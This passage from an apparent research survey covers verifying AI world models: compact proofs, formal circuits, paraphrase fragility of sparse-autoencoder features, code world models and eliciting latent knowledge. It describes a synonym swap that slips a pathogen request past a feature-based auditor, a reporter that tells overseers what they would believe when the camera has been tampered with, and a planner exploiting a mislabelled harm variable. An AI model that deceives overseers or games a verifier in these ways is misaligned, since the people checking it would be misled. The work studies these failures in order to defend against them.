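In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove how accurate the transformers are. They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP block, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

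There are only about 16.8 million possible lists, so running a network on all of them is already a proof. But each extra number in the list would multiply the work by 64, so the researchers looked for a shorter proof by working out how the networks choose their output. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one and copies the numbers it attends to into the output.

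One of their proofs uses only a little of this explanation. It relies on the fact that if such a network is right on certain simpler lists, which contain at most three different numbers, it is also right on the more varied lists made from the same numbers. Even shorter proofs use the whole explanation and assume the worst about everything it leaves out.

| Proof | Computing operations | Average accuracy proved |
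|---|---|---|
| Run every list | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Run only the simpler lists | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for tightening sums | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The first reduction shortens the proof by a factor of four million and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points. A further sixteenfold reduction lowers it by another 25 points. Among proofs of similar length, those for networks that fitted the explanation more closely proved higher accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations, whatever method produced the explanations.

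The main obstacle was small errors with no known pattern. The matrix that controls attention in these networks is almost entirely a single component, about 620 times as strong as the next, but it is a product of several other matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of those matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the proof worthless. This happened in a one-layer network, and errors can compound in many more ways in deeper networks.

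With a proved accuracy of 95.3%, the model could also still be wrong in up to 4.7% of cases, more than 200 times the collision probability of 0.0002 in the aisle-crossing example. The task needed no world model, because arithmetic determines which number is the largest.

### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for circuits that provably behave like the whole network. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, then have a standard verification tool limit the difference between the two outputs. Their circuits can carry three kinds of guarantee:

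- Input robustness means that the outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every input in a small region around some given images.
- Patching robustness means that the circuit stays within the tolerance whatever values the rest of the network takes, as long as inputs from a given region could produce those values.
- Minimality means that the circuit contains nothing superfluous, in one of four senses of increasing strength.

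A circuit can meet the weaker definitions of minimality and still contain unnecessary parts. Suppose a circuit adds three signals, A, B and −B. Removing B or −B alone changes the result, so every part seems necessary, yet removing both changes nothing. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a circuit with both kinds of robustness avoids this problem even if the search removes only one part at a time.

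They tested the method on small vision networks for handwritten digits, everyday objects, traffic signs and images from a taxiing aircraft. Circuits found by the usual method, which checks sample inputs, stayed within the tolerance across the whole region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The provable circuits always stayed within it and were only slightly larger. Finding a provable circuit took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for the usual method.

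This is an improvement, and it shows that passing a test on samples can mean little. But the guarantee covers only small changes to chosen images, and the circuit is still part of a neural network that someone has to interpret. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification tools can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

### Paraphrases that change the explanation

For language models, researchers usually interpret a readable substitute, such as a transcoder or a sparse autoencoder, instead of the network itself. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations from a small number of active features. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) checked whether the features stay the same when a sentence is reworded. In one of their examples, a synonym swap changed the features for a request about growing a pathogen culture to features about workplace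 culture, so an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

They compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording, in five families of open models. When they replaced a single word with a synonym, about 8 to 16 of the features remained in the top 20 in the worst layer, depending on the model and the type of substitute. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, about 2 to 11 remained. A stronger attack might leave fewer.

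Some of the features may have changed because the model's computation changed, rather than because of flaws in the substitutes. GPT-2, one of the models, changed its own prediction of the next token after 21% of the one-word replacements.

Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured the mismatch directly. For each layer of GPT-2, they proved an upper limit on the difference between the substitute and the part of the network it replaces, across a region of activations that includes the reworded sentences. They also searched for inputs that make the difference large. Both the proved limit and the largest differences they found grew in later layers, so the growth can't be explained only by weakness in the verification tool.

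Retraining one sparse autoencoder with the verifier in the loop cut its proved limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features provably survived rewording. Each proof also covers only one layer. Connecting the proofs would require showing that every output of one layer falls inside the region verified for the next. For the layer examined most closely, the verified region was still about five times too small.

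### Hardness results after October 2026

Ladner and Althoff's negative results are measurements and proved limits for particular networks, so they don't depend on conjectures about computational complexity. The general hardness results come from *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025), which studies how the difficulty of finding circuits in MLPs grows in the worst case. Whether the problems it studies are intractable depends on unproved conjectures.

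| Problem | Result | Conjecture behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that matches the network on one input | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Find one that matches on every possible input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | P ≠ NP; to be harder than the first problem, also NP ≠ Σ₂ᵖ |
| Do either in a network with few layers | W[1]-hard | FPT ≠ W[1] |

In the first problem, a proposed circuit is easy to check but hard to find. In the second, even checking is hard, because the circuit might fail on an untested input. The third result means that keeping the network shallow does not, in general, make the search manageable.

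*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof in October 2026, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. The first two results don't rely on the hypothesis, and P versus NP remains open. The third doesn't rely on it directly either, but the hypothesis would have implied that FPT ≠ W[1], so the refutation removes an important reason to believe that conjecture without disproving it. Faster algorithms for 3-SAT might help with the first problem, which can be translated into a logic problem, but the translation may be so large that it cancels the gain.

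These results are less discouraging for verification than they look. They concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests they are not. The difficulty is also in finding a *small* circuit, and a verifier can accept a larger one if people can still audit it.

Adolfi and colleagues also found an easier problem, in which an algorithm can quickly find a circuit that matches the network on one input, together with one neuron whose removal breaks the match. The circuit may contain many useless parts and may fail on other inputs. The researchers argue that popular search methods are suited to finding such circuits, which would explain why some impressive circuits fail outside the data used to find them.

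### Estimating behaviour without a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, proposes handling compounding errors differently, by estimating the total error instead of proving a bound on it. If 100 errors of 0.01 all have the same sign, they add up to 1. If their signs are random and independent, the total is typically about 0.1. A proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless somebody can rule it out, but an estimate can assume the signs are random and independent until somebody finds a reason not to. Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing the demand for proof in a similar way.

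*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by an ARC researcher in a personal capacity, explains how such an estimate differs from ordinary sampling. The task is to estimate an average score over every number up to 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, a surplus of 40. Sampling divides the surplus by 1,000 and estimates the average at 0.04. ARC's kind of estimator starts from zero, assumes that the checked numbers carry no information about the others, and divides the surplus by 2³⁰, which gives about 0.00000004. The researcher says the independence assumption would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to prove in November 2026.

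For a neural network, the estimator starts from a description of the inputs and calculates summary statistics layer by layer. ARC has an algorithm for MLPs that does this more efficiently than sampling, on average over networks with random weights. ARC hopes to estimate how often a trained model would do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in a test, and then train the model until the estimate is low enough.

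But trained networks are far from random, so the estimator needs a description of the structure that training has put into them. The ARC researcher admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of this. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC plans to watch the structure form during training.

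Even if the plan works, an estimate that rests on unproved independence assumptions is not a sound bound. Such an estimate may be the more realistic goal for large networks, but it would give a verifier much less than guaranteed-safe AI requires.

ARC is willing to learn about the outside world from samples, because nothing has shaped nature to look good to people or to deceive them. It treats the network differently, since training may have done exactly that.

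### A small model with a measured error

Samples are also the basis of the most direct work on matching the world. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees*, start with a policy that a network has learned by reinforcement learning, in an environment whose rules they treat as unknown. They turn it into a small model and a simpler policy:

1. They run the original policy and record the states, actions and rewards.
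2. They train an encoder that gives each real state a code of 9 to 16 bits, so the model has between 512 and 65,536 states. Some bits are reserved for labels such as "crashed", so the terms in the safety specification keep their meaning.
3. At the same time, they learn the transition probabilities between codes, and a distilled policy that chooses actions from the code alone.
4. They run the distilled policy in the real environment and measure how well the model predicts what happens.

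For the last step, let P̄ be the model's transition function, φ(s) the code for state s, and a the action. Over T steps, the measured loss is

L = (1/T) Σ [1 − P̄(φ(s_{t+1}) | φ(s_t), a_t)].

At each step, this adds the probability that the model gave to everything except what actually happened. A standard statistical inequality then shows how much data is enough. After

T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²)

steps drawn from the policy's long-run behaviour, the measured loss is within ε of its true average, with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of 0.01 and a confidence of 99.5%, this is about 33,400 steps, however complicated the environment is.

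The loss limits how wrong a safety calculation in the model can be. Suppose the verifier calculates the probability of a crash, with a crash t steps ahead counting only γᵗ as much as an immediate one. On average over the situations that the distilled policy encounters, the answers in the model and in the real environment differ by at most

γL / (1 − γ).

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five standard simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. The distilled policies eventually performed about as well as the originals, but in most runs the measured loss was between 0.2 and 0.6. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.2 gives a limit of 19.8, which is too large to be useful because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. A limit of 0.01 would require a loss of about 0.0001, and measuring the loss that precisely with the same confidence would take over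 300 million steps.

The true mismatch is probably smaller than these figures. If a worker turns left or right with equal probability, a perfect model gives each direction a probability of one half, and its measured loss at that step is still one half. So the measured loss includes both the model's errors and the world's randomness, and more data can't separate them.

The bound also covers only the distilled policy, not the original network or any other policy. It assumes that the system keeps returning to all its usual situations, as a simulator does when it restarts after each attempt. Because the bound applies to an average, a model can satisfy it easily and still be badly wrong about a shortcut that the robot almost never takes. Delgrange and colleagues give a separate bound on how differently two situations with the same code can behave, but it grows as the situations become rarer. If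 one of them comes up once in 10,000 steps, this bound is at least 10,000 times as large as the average one.

This method takes its transition probabilities from recorded experience, not from the original network. The network only determines which situations appear in the training data and provides behavior for the new policy to imitate, so "distillation" overstates its role. This makes the model easier to trust, because the network's errors about the world don't pass directly into it. But the method also can't recover anything the network has learned about the world that is missing from the recordings.

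*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) presents a later version that trains the model to reduce the error bounds directly. The earlier method used a substitute that was not guaranteed to reduce them. The new method was up to ten times faster and generally produced better models. The paper also uses it to verify simple properties about the time until a failure.

### Certificates that change with the model

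Delgrange's 2026 paper proposes "foundation world models", which would keep such guarantees up to date while an agent learns. Each part of the model would have its own reliability estimate, and the agent would plan only as far ahead as these estimates allow. If traffic in the warehouse changed and the safety margin shrank, the verifier could reject a risky new policy and send the robot to collect data where the model is weakest.

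Safe policy improvement already provides one ingredient for small problems. The agent keeps a set of all the models that fit its data and adopts a new policy only if it is provably no worse than the old one under every model in the set. This handles ignorance better than an average error does, because when the agent has little data about a shortcut, many models in which the shortcut is dangerous still fit. However, existing methods need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments. Delgrange's paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

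### What people can prove today

Researchers have proved that an explanation matches its network only for one-layer transformers on toy tasks, small vision networks near chosen images, and single layers of small language models. Proofs that a model matches the world cover models with up to 65,536 states, but only in simulators and on average over one policy's experience. Their error bounds are often too loose to be useful. Nobody has proved either kind of match for a complete language model.

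Matching the world is a better target for guaranteed-safe AI than matching the source network, because any data that could show that the network is right about the world could also test the extracted model directly. Proving a match with the network is worthwhile mainly when the network learned from data that people can't collect again and there is some other reason to believe it learned correctly.

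## Can people and AI write the world model instead?

If a world model must be judged against data about the world, it need not be extracted from a trained network. People can write it themselves, as engineers have done for decades, or have a language model write it. Using a language model is still partly extraction, because the finished program contains some of what the language model learned in training.

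### Aircraft that must not collide

ACAS X, a system developed by the American aviation regulator, tells a pilot to climb, descend or hold when another aircraft comes dangerously close. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) proves that under stated conditions the pilot can always avoid a near collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

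Their world model needs only a few variables, mainly the horizontal distance and height difference between the two aircraft and how fast each is changing. The physics is ordinary motion under acceleration. The model sets limits on the two pilots' behavior instead of predicting it. It assumes that a pilot who follows an instruction accelerates at no less than a quarter of gravitational acceleration, and that the other aircraft's vertical acceleration never exceeds a fixed maximum.

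In a simplified case, another aircraft approaches at the same height, flying level, and the distance shrinks by 800 feet per second. ACAS X tells the pilot to climb at 25 feet per second. If the pilot takes 5 seconds to react and then accelerates at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft reaches that speed after another 3.1 seconds and has gained 39 of the 100 feet it needs. The remaining 61 feet take 2.4 seconds. The whole manoeuvre lasts about 10.6 seconds, so it works if the aircraft are at least 9,000 feet apart when the instruction comes. The proofs use symbols in place of these numbers, so they cover every such case.

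The real system picks its instructions from a table that would require checking at least half a trillion cases directly. Researchers therefore defined "safe regions", conditions on position and speed under which they proved that following a given instruction never leads to a near collision. An instruction is safe if it keeps the aircraft inside such a region. The world model stays small even though the controller is enormous, and proponents of guaranteed-safe AI hope to achieve the same with neural networks.

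Handmade models can leave things out too. Earlier proofs for ACAS X assumed that the other aircraft flew in a straight line, so they didn't apply if it turned. Cleaveland and colleagues removed this assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may make the worst permitted choice. They still need a limit on acceleration, because no strategy can escape an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) describes the ACAS X models as safe under certain assumptions, such as those about the pilot's reaction time.

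*Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015) lists similar work on air traffic, including a machine-checked algorithm for resolving conflicts between aircraft and proofs about curved avoidance manoeuvres. All these problems involve a few moving bodies whose mechanics people already understood, so the modellers had to choose what to include but didn't have to discover the transition law.

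### Propose, test, repair

When people don't know the rules in advance, a language model can propose them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with WorldCoder, a 2024 system that uses a language model to write a simulator in Python. The simulator then predicts each next state without further calls to the language model, whereas other systems use the language model itself to simulate every step. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that people can inspect, replay and verify the program separately from the language model that wrote it.

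Code world models generally come from a loop:

1. An agent acts in the environment and records each state, action and result.
2. A language model writes a transition function that would explain the records.
3. A checker replays the recorded actions in the program and compares its predictions with what happened.
4. The language model receives every mismatch as a counterexample and repairs the program.

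*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) combined such repairs with Monte Carlo tree search to help choose which drafts to develop further.

An example puzzle game in *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) shows what the loop can miss. Clicking a square changes it to the next colour in a fixed order, and a program with only this rule fits the early records perfectly. In later levels, a click may also change nearby squares, so the program's predictions fail and the language model has to add this effect. Until then, the program passes the replay test without the missing rule.

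If people can state the rules, code has a clear advantage over step-by-step prediction by a language model, because a correct program makes no small errors that compound. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, gave language models plain-language rules for three small simulated worlds. The resulting programs were exact on all 24 test runs of 20 steps, while a language model that predicted each step itself completed none of them without error.

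But "verified" means less here than in the ACAS X proofs. Schwoebel and colleagues accept a program if it runs and preserves certain declared properties. When a weak 3-billion-parameter language model wrote the programs, every program passed these checks, although none was correct in all its branches.

### Multiplying many small experts

A single program for a whole world becomes hard to find as the world gets more complicated. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, have a language model write hundreds of small programs instead. Each one is an "expert" on a single rule, such as how a player moves on touching a ladder. The world model is their weighted product:

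p(o′ | h, a) ∝ Π p_i(o′ | h, a)^θ_i,

where o′ is the next observation, h the history, a the action, p_i the prediction of expert i, and θ_i its weight. The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling so that they add up to 1.

The language model writes ordinary Python, which the system converts into probabilities. If a program sets the player's vertical speed to some value, that value gets most of the probability and every other value gets a little. If the program doesn't mention an attribute, all of that attribute's values get equal probability, so the program has no influence on it after rescaling.

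Suppose a player on a ladder presses "up". One expert predicts climbing, and another, written for players in mid-air, wrongly predicts a fall. With invented numbers, the product looks like this:

| Next vertical movement | Climbing expert | Falling expert | Product with weights 1 and 1 | Product with weights 2 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.486 | 0.984 |
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
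| Down | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.486 | 0.013 |

In the last column, "up" starts as 0.9² × 0.05^0.5, or about 0.181. The other two rows start as 0.0006 and 0.0024, and dividing each of the three numbers by their sum gives the probabilities. With equal weights, climbing and falling are equally likely. If recorded players on ladders always climb, fitting the weights to the records gives the climbing expert more weight. The system deletes any expert whose weight falls below 0.01.

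Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on Pong and on Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must use ladders and avoid a skull to reach a key. For each game, they gave the system a demonstration of less than a minute, then let its agent play at most 3,000 more steps. One baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that learns a policy without a world model.

| Method | Pong (−21 to 21) | Montezuma's Revenge |
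|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with the same planner | −17.0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 0 |

PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge had over 4,000 lines of code, while WorldCoder's had fewer than 100 and let the player fly around the map. PoE-World predicted the complete next observation correctly in only 31% of 1,000 random frames, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. An agent can cope with these errors because it sees what happened and plans again, but a verifier needs a model that predicts the whole course of events correctly in advance.

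Each expert gives unlikely values a small probability, which makes the model permissive. This resembles a sound over-approximation, but the probabilities have no proved bounds. The system also learns hard constraints that rule out "physically impossible" scenes. These constraints raised the share of successful planning attempts in Montezuma's Revenge from two in nine to five in nine. However, a constraint learned from a short demonstration could also rule out something rare but real.

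### Random worlds and unknown games

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tests a system called OneLife in a harder setting. OneLife learns from a single episode of Crafter-OO, a survival game with random events and zombies, without rewards or goals set by people. Each rule in its model has a precondition and an effect. A rule contributes to a prediction only when its precondition holds, and each observation changes only the weights of the rules that contributed.

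The main test was to pick the true next state from a list in which every other state broke the game's rules. OneLife ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% for PoE-World's weight-fitting method using the same rules and 8.5% for guessing. OneLife also did better in 16 of 23 scenarios, but it usually ranked an impossible state above the true one.

The learned model could still compare plans. In three scenarios, its simulations correctly showed which of two plans was better, such as making a sword before fighting zombies rather than fighting at once. But it predicted 1.67 units of damage per second for fighting at once, when the true figure was 1.0. Ranking plans correctly is enough to choose between them, but a safety limit depends on the predicted number itself.

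The games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from 2026, come without instructions, so an agent has to discover the objects, the rules and the goal. A score of 100 means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. OPINE-World adds to the usual loop a record of how each type of object has responded to each action. This record directs the agent towards interactions that it has rarely tried or that have given conflicting results. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 on its own. With OPINE-World, it scored 78.4 and completed 20 of the 25 public games. Without the record, the system scored 58.2 and completed 12 games. The best of the other systems in the comparison scored 63.7.

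This is encouraging for the forklift problem, because the agent tests interactions that its model doesn't yet explain. But Courtis and colleagues tested only games without randomness, and they acknowledge that replay guarantees nothing about objects the agent has never encountered. In a warehouse, an experiment that reveals a missing rule might also cause an accident.

Strong agents may not need an explicit model to play well. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared versions of one coding agent on the same 25 games. With GPT-5.5, agents that kept only written notes about the rules scored higher than agents that also had to maintain a simulator. A version that had to simplify its simulator and replay its records exactly did best in all four main settings. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, this version scored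 98.8. The version with notes scored 96.0 and also completed every level, at less than a third of the token cost. (The games were public before the model's release, so it may have seen them in training.)

*Tycho* (2026) found a clearer benefit on ARC-AGI-3, where an agent using its best method for maintaining a world-model program scored 9.4 points higher than the same agent without a world model. Because the results are mixed, an AI developer who cares only about performance may see no reason to build a readable model, so people who want one for verification will probably have to insist on it.

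Physical contact remains difficult to model in code. In simulated control tasks, *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai, 2026) reached an average planning success of 69% with code models, 23.5 percentage points more than the best earlier code method. The models came close to the true physics engine for moving around and grasping, but did worse when objects had to push each other, which a model meant to prevent injuries must predict well.

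### Small models on demand and hybrid models

A verifier may not need one large model if an AI can write a small one for each question. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built to study how people reason. The system read short stories about sports such as canoe racing and judged the athletes' strength or predicted the next winner.

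A language model first translates the observations and questions into code. It writes down relevant background knowledge, for example that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which variables depend on which. It then uses these to write a probabilistic program, and a standard inference algorithm calculates the answers. Across three experiments, these answers were closer to people's judgments than the answers the language model gave alone. In the last experiment, other participants had added new details to the stories, so the system had to introduce variables that nobody had planned for.

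A small model would be much easier to audit. But it could match human judgment and still be inaccurate, and the approach works only if the language model chooses the right variables.

Other researchers keep the neural network and add written rules to it. In *NeSyS*, the system that Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, describe, a language model gives each possible outcome a probability p, and Python rules adjust it to

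p̃ = p · exp(γE),

where E is the weighted sum of the rules' scores and γ sets their influence. The system picks the outcome with the highest p̃. Zhao and colleagues tested it with multiple-choice questions about three environments. In two of them, a network with 4 billion parameters gave these results:

| Environment | Network alone | Rules alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (simple science experiments) | 68.5% | 58.4% | 71.0% |
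| WebShop (an online shop) | 46.1% | 90.8% | 92.6% |

Rules can predict most of what happens in a shop with rigid page logic, but the network captures things about experiments that the rules don't contain. The gap in ScienceWorld probably overstates how much is hard to write as rules, because GPT-5-mini wrote the rules to correct the network's mistakes rather than to describe the whole environment. A verifier couldn't rely on the combined model, because the rules only make outcomes that break them less likely, and the rest of the prediction still comes from an unreadable network.

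### Ruthenis's plan to compress the world into code

In 2023 Thane Ruthenis wanted to interpret a network's world model and discard the rest of the network. Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) instead proposes producing a world model directly, by compressing a huge, varied dataset into the shortest possible description in a language people understand, such as Python.

The reasoning is that the shortest description contains no repetition. For example, the features that many cells share would be described once, in a general concept of a cell. The result should be a hierarchy of concepts, each simple to understand given the earlier ones. A neural network hidden inside the description would be wasteful, because each of its parameters would add to the length. If describing the data required concepts that people don't yet have, the shortest way to define them should also be a chain of simple steps.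 Neural networks could still search for the description, as long as their output is symbolic.

Ruthenis divides the work into three problems:

- The first is to learn a high-level concept from many examples of the same structure. Ruthenis considers the theory well developed.
- The second is to recognise a known structure in a new form. The front page of a newsletter, for instance, refers to different events every day. Ruthenis has a concept for this but no formal definition.
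- The third is to sort raw data into sets that share a structure. This work has hardly begun, and it is needed because the first two problems each require a solution to the other.

Ruthenis optimistically expects the project to take three to five years. Until it produces a system, its main support is the argument that, because people understand complicated things by breaking them into parts, the world must be describable in parts and people must be able to read their own world models.

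One commenter called this last claim very false. People can ride a bicycle or type without being able to explain how, and if they could read out their visual knowledge, painting would be easy to learn. Native speakers recognise grammatical mistakes long before anyone teaches them the rules. Ruthenis had acknowledged in a footnote that some parts of human world models may be accessible only to intuition, but thought the models were "symbolic enough".

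The bicycle example matters less for verification than it seems to. Riding is a policy, whereas the world model is the law that describes how a leaning bicycle moves, and a physicist can write that down without being a good rider. Vision is a more serious problem. Before a verifier can use any rule about workers, something has to find the workers in a camera image, and nobody knows how to write a short program that does this. PoE-World and OneLife avoid this problem by starting from lists of objects. A robot in a real warehouse would need a trained network to supply the list, and the safety proof would need a separate bound on that network's mistakes.

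### Formal proofs written by AI

AI can already write formal proofs of major results. Fortnow reported that OpenAI had used AI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a machine-checked proof. If AI agents can also write very long formal works, the labour of writing will no longer limit the size of a formal model.

A world model written by people and AI could still be wrong. When AI agents write proofs, a proof checker tests every step exactly, so the agents can fail thousands of times without anyone reading the attempts. People only have to check that the final theorem and its definitions mean what they should. The rules of a world model are more like axioms, because nothing inside the formal system can show that they are true. A mistake in PoE-World's 4,000 lines could be found only by comparing the model with data or by having someone read the code.

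AI's skill at formal proof is more directly useful for the mathematical work around a world model. A proof checker can settle whether a small model is a sound over-approximation of a more detailed one. Experts could write a detailed model from known physics, and AI agents could then derive the smaller model that the verifier needs, with a proof that it allows every behaviour the detailed model allows. People would still have to audit the detailed model, preferably in a language designed for the purpose, like those that ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is funding.

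### How extraction compares with writing

Writing a world model is more likely to cover what matters than extracting one. People and AI can describe actions that no sensible agent would take, and they can add a variable as soon as somebody thinks of it. A language model trained on accident reports may well include forklifts, whereas the warehouse robot's network never learned about them, so there is nothing to extract. Extraction could do better if a network had learned a variable that nobody has named yet, but probes and questions about goals both require people to name the variable first.

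How accurate a written world model can be depends on what people already know. Written code can be exact if the rules are known, as in the worlds that Schwoebel and colleagues tested. An unknown collision rate has to come from measurements, and a plausible number from a language model is only a guess. If the measurements still exist, people can fit a written model to them directly. The best argument for going through a network is the dark matter formula, which was more accurate than the one scientists had designed by hand. A fair test today would give the same data to a coding agent and see whether it finds an equally good formula without extracting it from a network.

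Written models should be easier to audit than extracted ones, because their variables have names and each rule can come with a reason. Extraction so far tends to produce tables of probabilities or long lists of partial rules. But readable code can still contain errors that are easy to overlook, and researchers have mostly scored code world models on prediction and game play, not on how many hours a careful audit would take. One test would be to plant known errors in a model of several thousand lines and count how many the reviewers catch.

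Writing a world model works least well for tacit knowledge. A language model can put into a program only what it can express as code, and it may omit other knowledge for reasons that are harder to detect. Extraction is meant to recover what is left out, but in large networks it has so far recovered only fragments.

For now, writing a world model is more practical than extracting one from a trained network, and the network may be most useful for checking the written model. People could run the network and the written program on the same situations and look for outcomes that the network gives a substantial probability but the program rules out. If data or an expert confirms the network's prediction, an agent can add the missing rule. If nobody can tell which is right, the verifier can widen the program's limits to allow both outcomes. This would use some of what the network has learned without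 anyone having to decode it, but it can't reveal a danger that is missing from both the network and the program.

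## Can an extracted model be trusted about facts nobody can check?

People have to know what a network's answers and internal variables refer to before they can use what it has learned, whether they extract a world model from it or check a written one against it. They can check an answer or variable that is supposed to represent a braking distance by measuring the distance and comparing. They have no such test for an accident that nobody sees, where the network's knowledge would be especially useful.

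### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from ARC, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A trained predictor receives the vault camera's video so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next. A search then picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

Some of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. They might lead to someone replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera, and the video would still look perfect. The predictor has to account for the tampering to predict that video correctly, so its activations should contain information about the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training an AI system to report such information honestly.

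The obvious method is to add a "reporter", a second output that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. But two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. A "direct translator" reads the diamond's location from the activations and expresses it in human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

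| What happens | What a viewer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it after tampering with the camera | It is there | "No" | "Yes" |

People can label only the first two rows reliably, so the training data doesn't favour the direct translator. If people mislabel some cases, the data favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

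Christiano and colleagues proposed a series of remedies and looked for a counterexample to each. One is to have people plan tricks and label the results, since they know what really happened. But a reporter could then simulate the best human reasoning, and would still miss tricks that no human could understand. Another is to penalise complicated reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But if the predictor represents the world as atoms, translating its state into "two people are in the room" may be even more complicated. A third is to compare answers across similar cases. This would expose a reporter that mentions tampering only when a clue is visible, unless it had also learned to keep its answers consistent.

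The predictor may also have no variable that corresponds to "diamond", which is known as ontology mismatch. This would be a problem for any extraction method that starts from a list of human concepts.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved part of this argument formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own causal model. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, a training method that does not favor any agent over others that perform equally well may still produce a simulator.

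The second theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. It also doesn't rule out methods that use the network's internals to favor some mechanisms over others. But Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables, so ontology mismatch is an additional difficulty.

### A wrong label in a valid proof

Suppose researchers extract a model of the warehouse and need a variable for "person unharmed". They train a probe on the network's activations, using labels from staff who reviewed the camera footage. The probe may instead find the variable "a reviewer would see no injury", which has the same values as "person unharmed" on the labelled footage.

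They differ where the cameras can't see. In this example, with invented numbers, the specification allows at most a 0.0005 probability of harm per delivery.

| Route | True probability of harm | Probability of visible harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aisle, in full view | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | No proof |
| Side aisle, mostly out of view | 0.0040 | 0.0002 | Proof succeeds |

The proof is valid, but the robot now takes the route where it hurts people five times as often. A planner that searches for policies the verifier will accept would tend to exploit the wrong label, just as it exploits other errors in a model.

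More footage from the same cameras would not expose the error. Swapping activations between runs could confirm that the network uses the variable, but could not show which of the two meanings the variable has.

Calculating a model from the agent's choices has a similar weakness. Richens and Everitt proved that a sufficiently robust agent must have learned the causes in its environment, but Friedl and colleagues point out that this result takes the agent's goal as given. If a robot has learned to avoid recorded collisions, its choices reveal the probability of a recorded collision, and someone extracting the model may mistake this for the probability of any collision.

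People who write the model themselves can define harm as, for example, a contact force above a stated limit, but a sensor still has to measure the force.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

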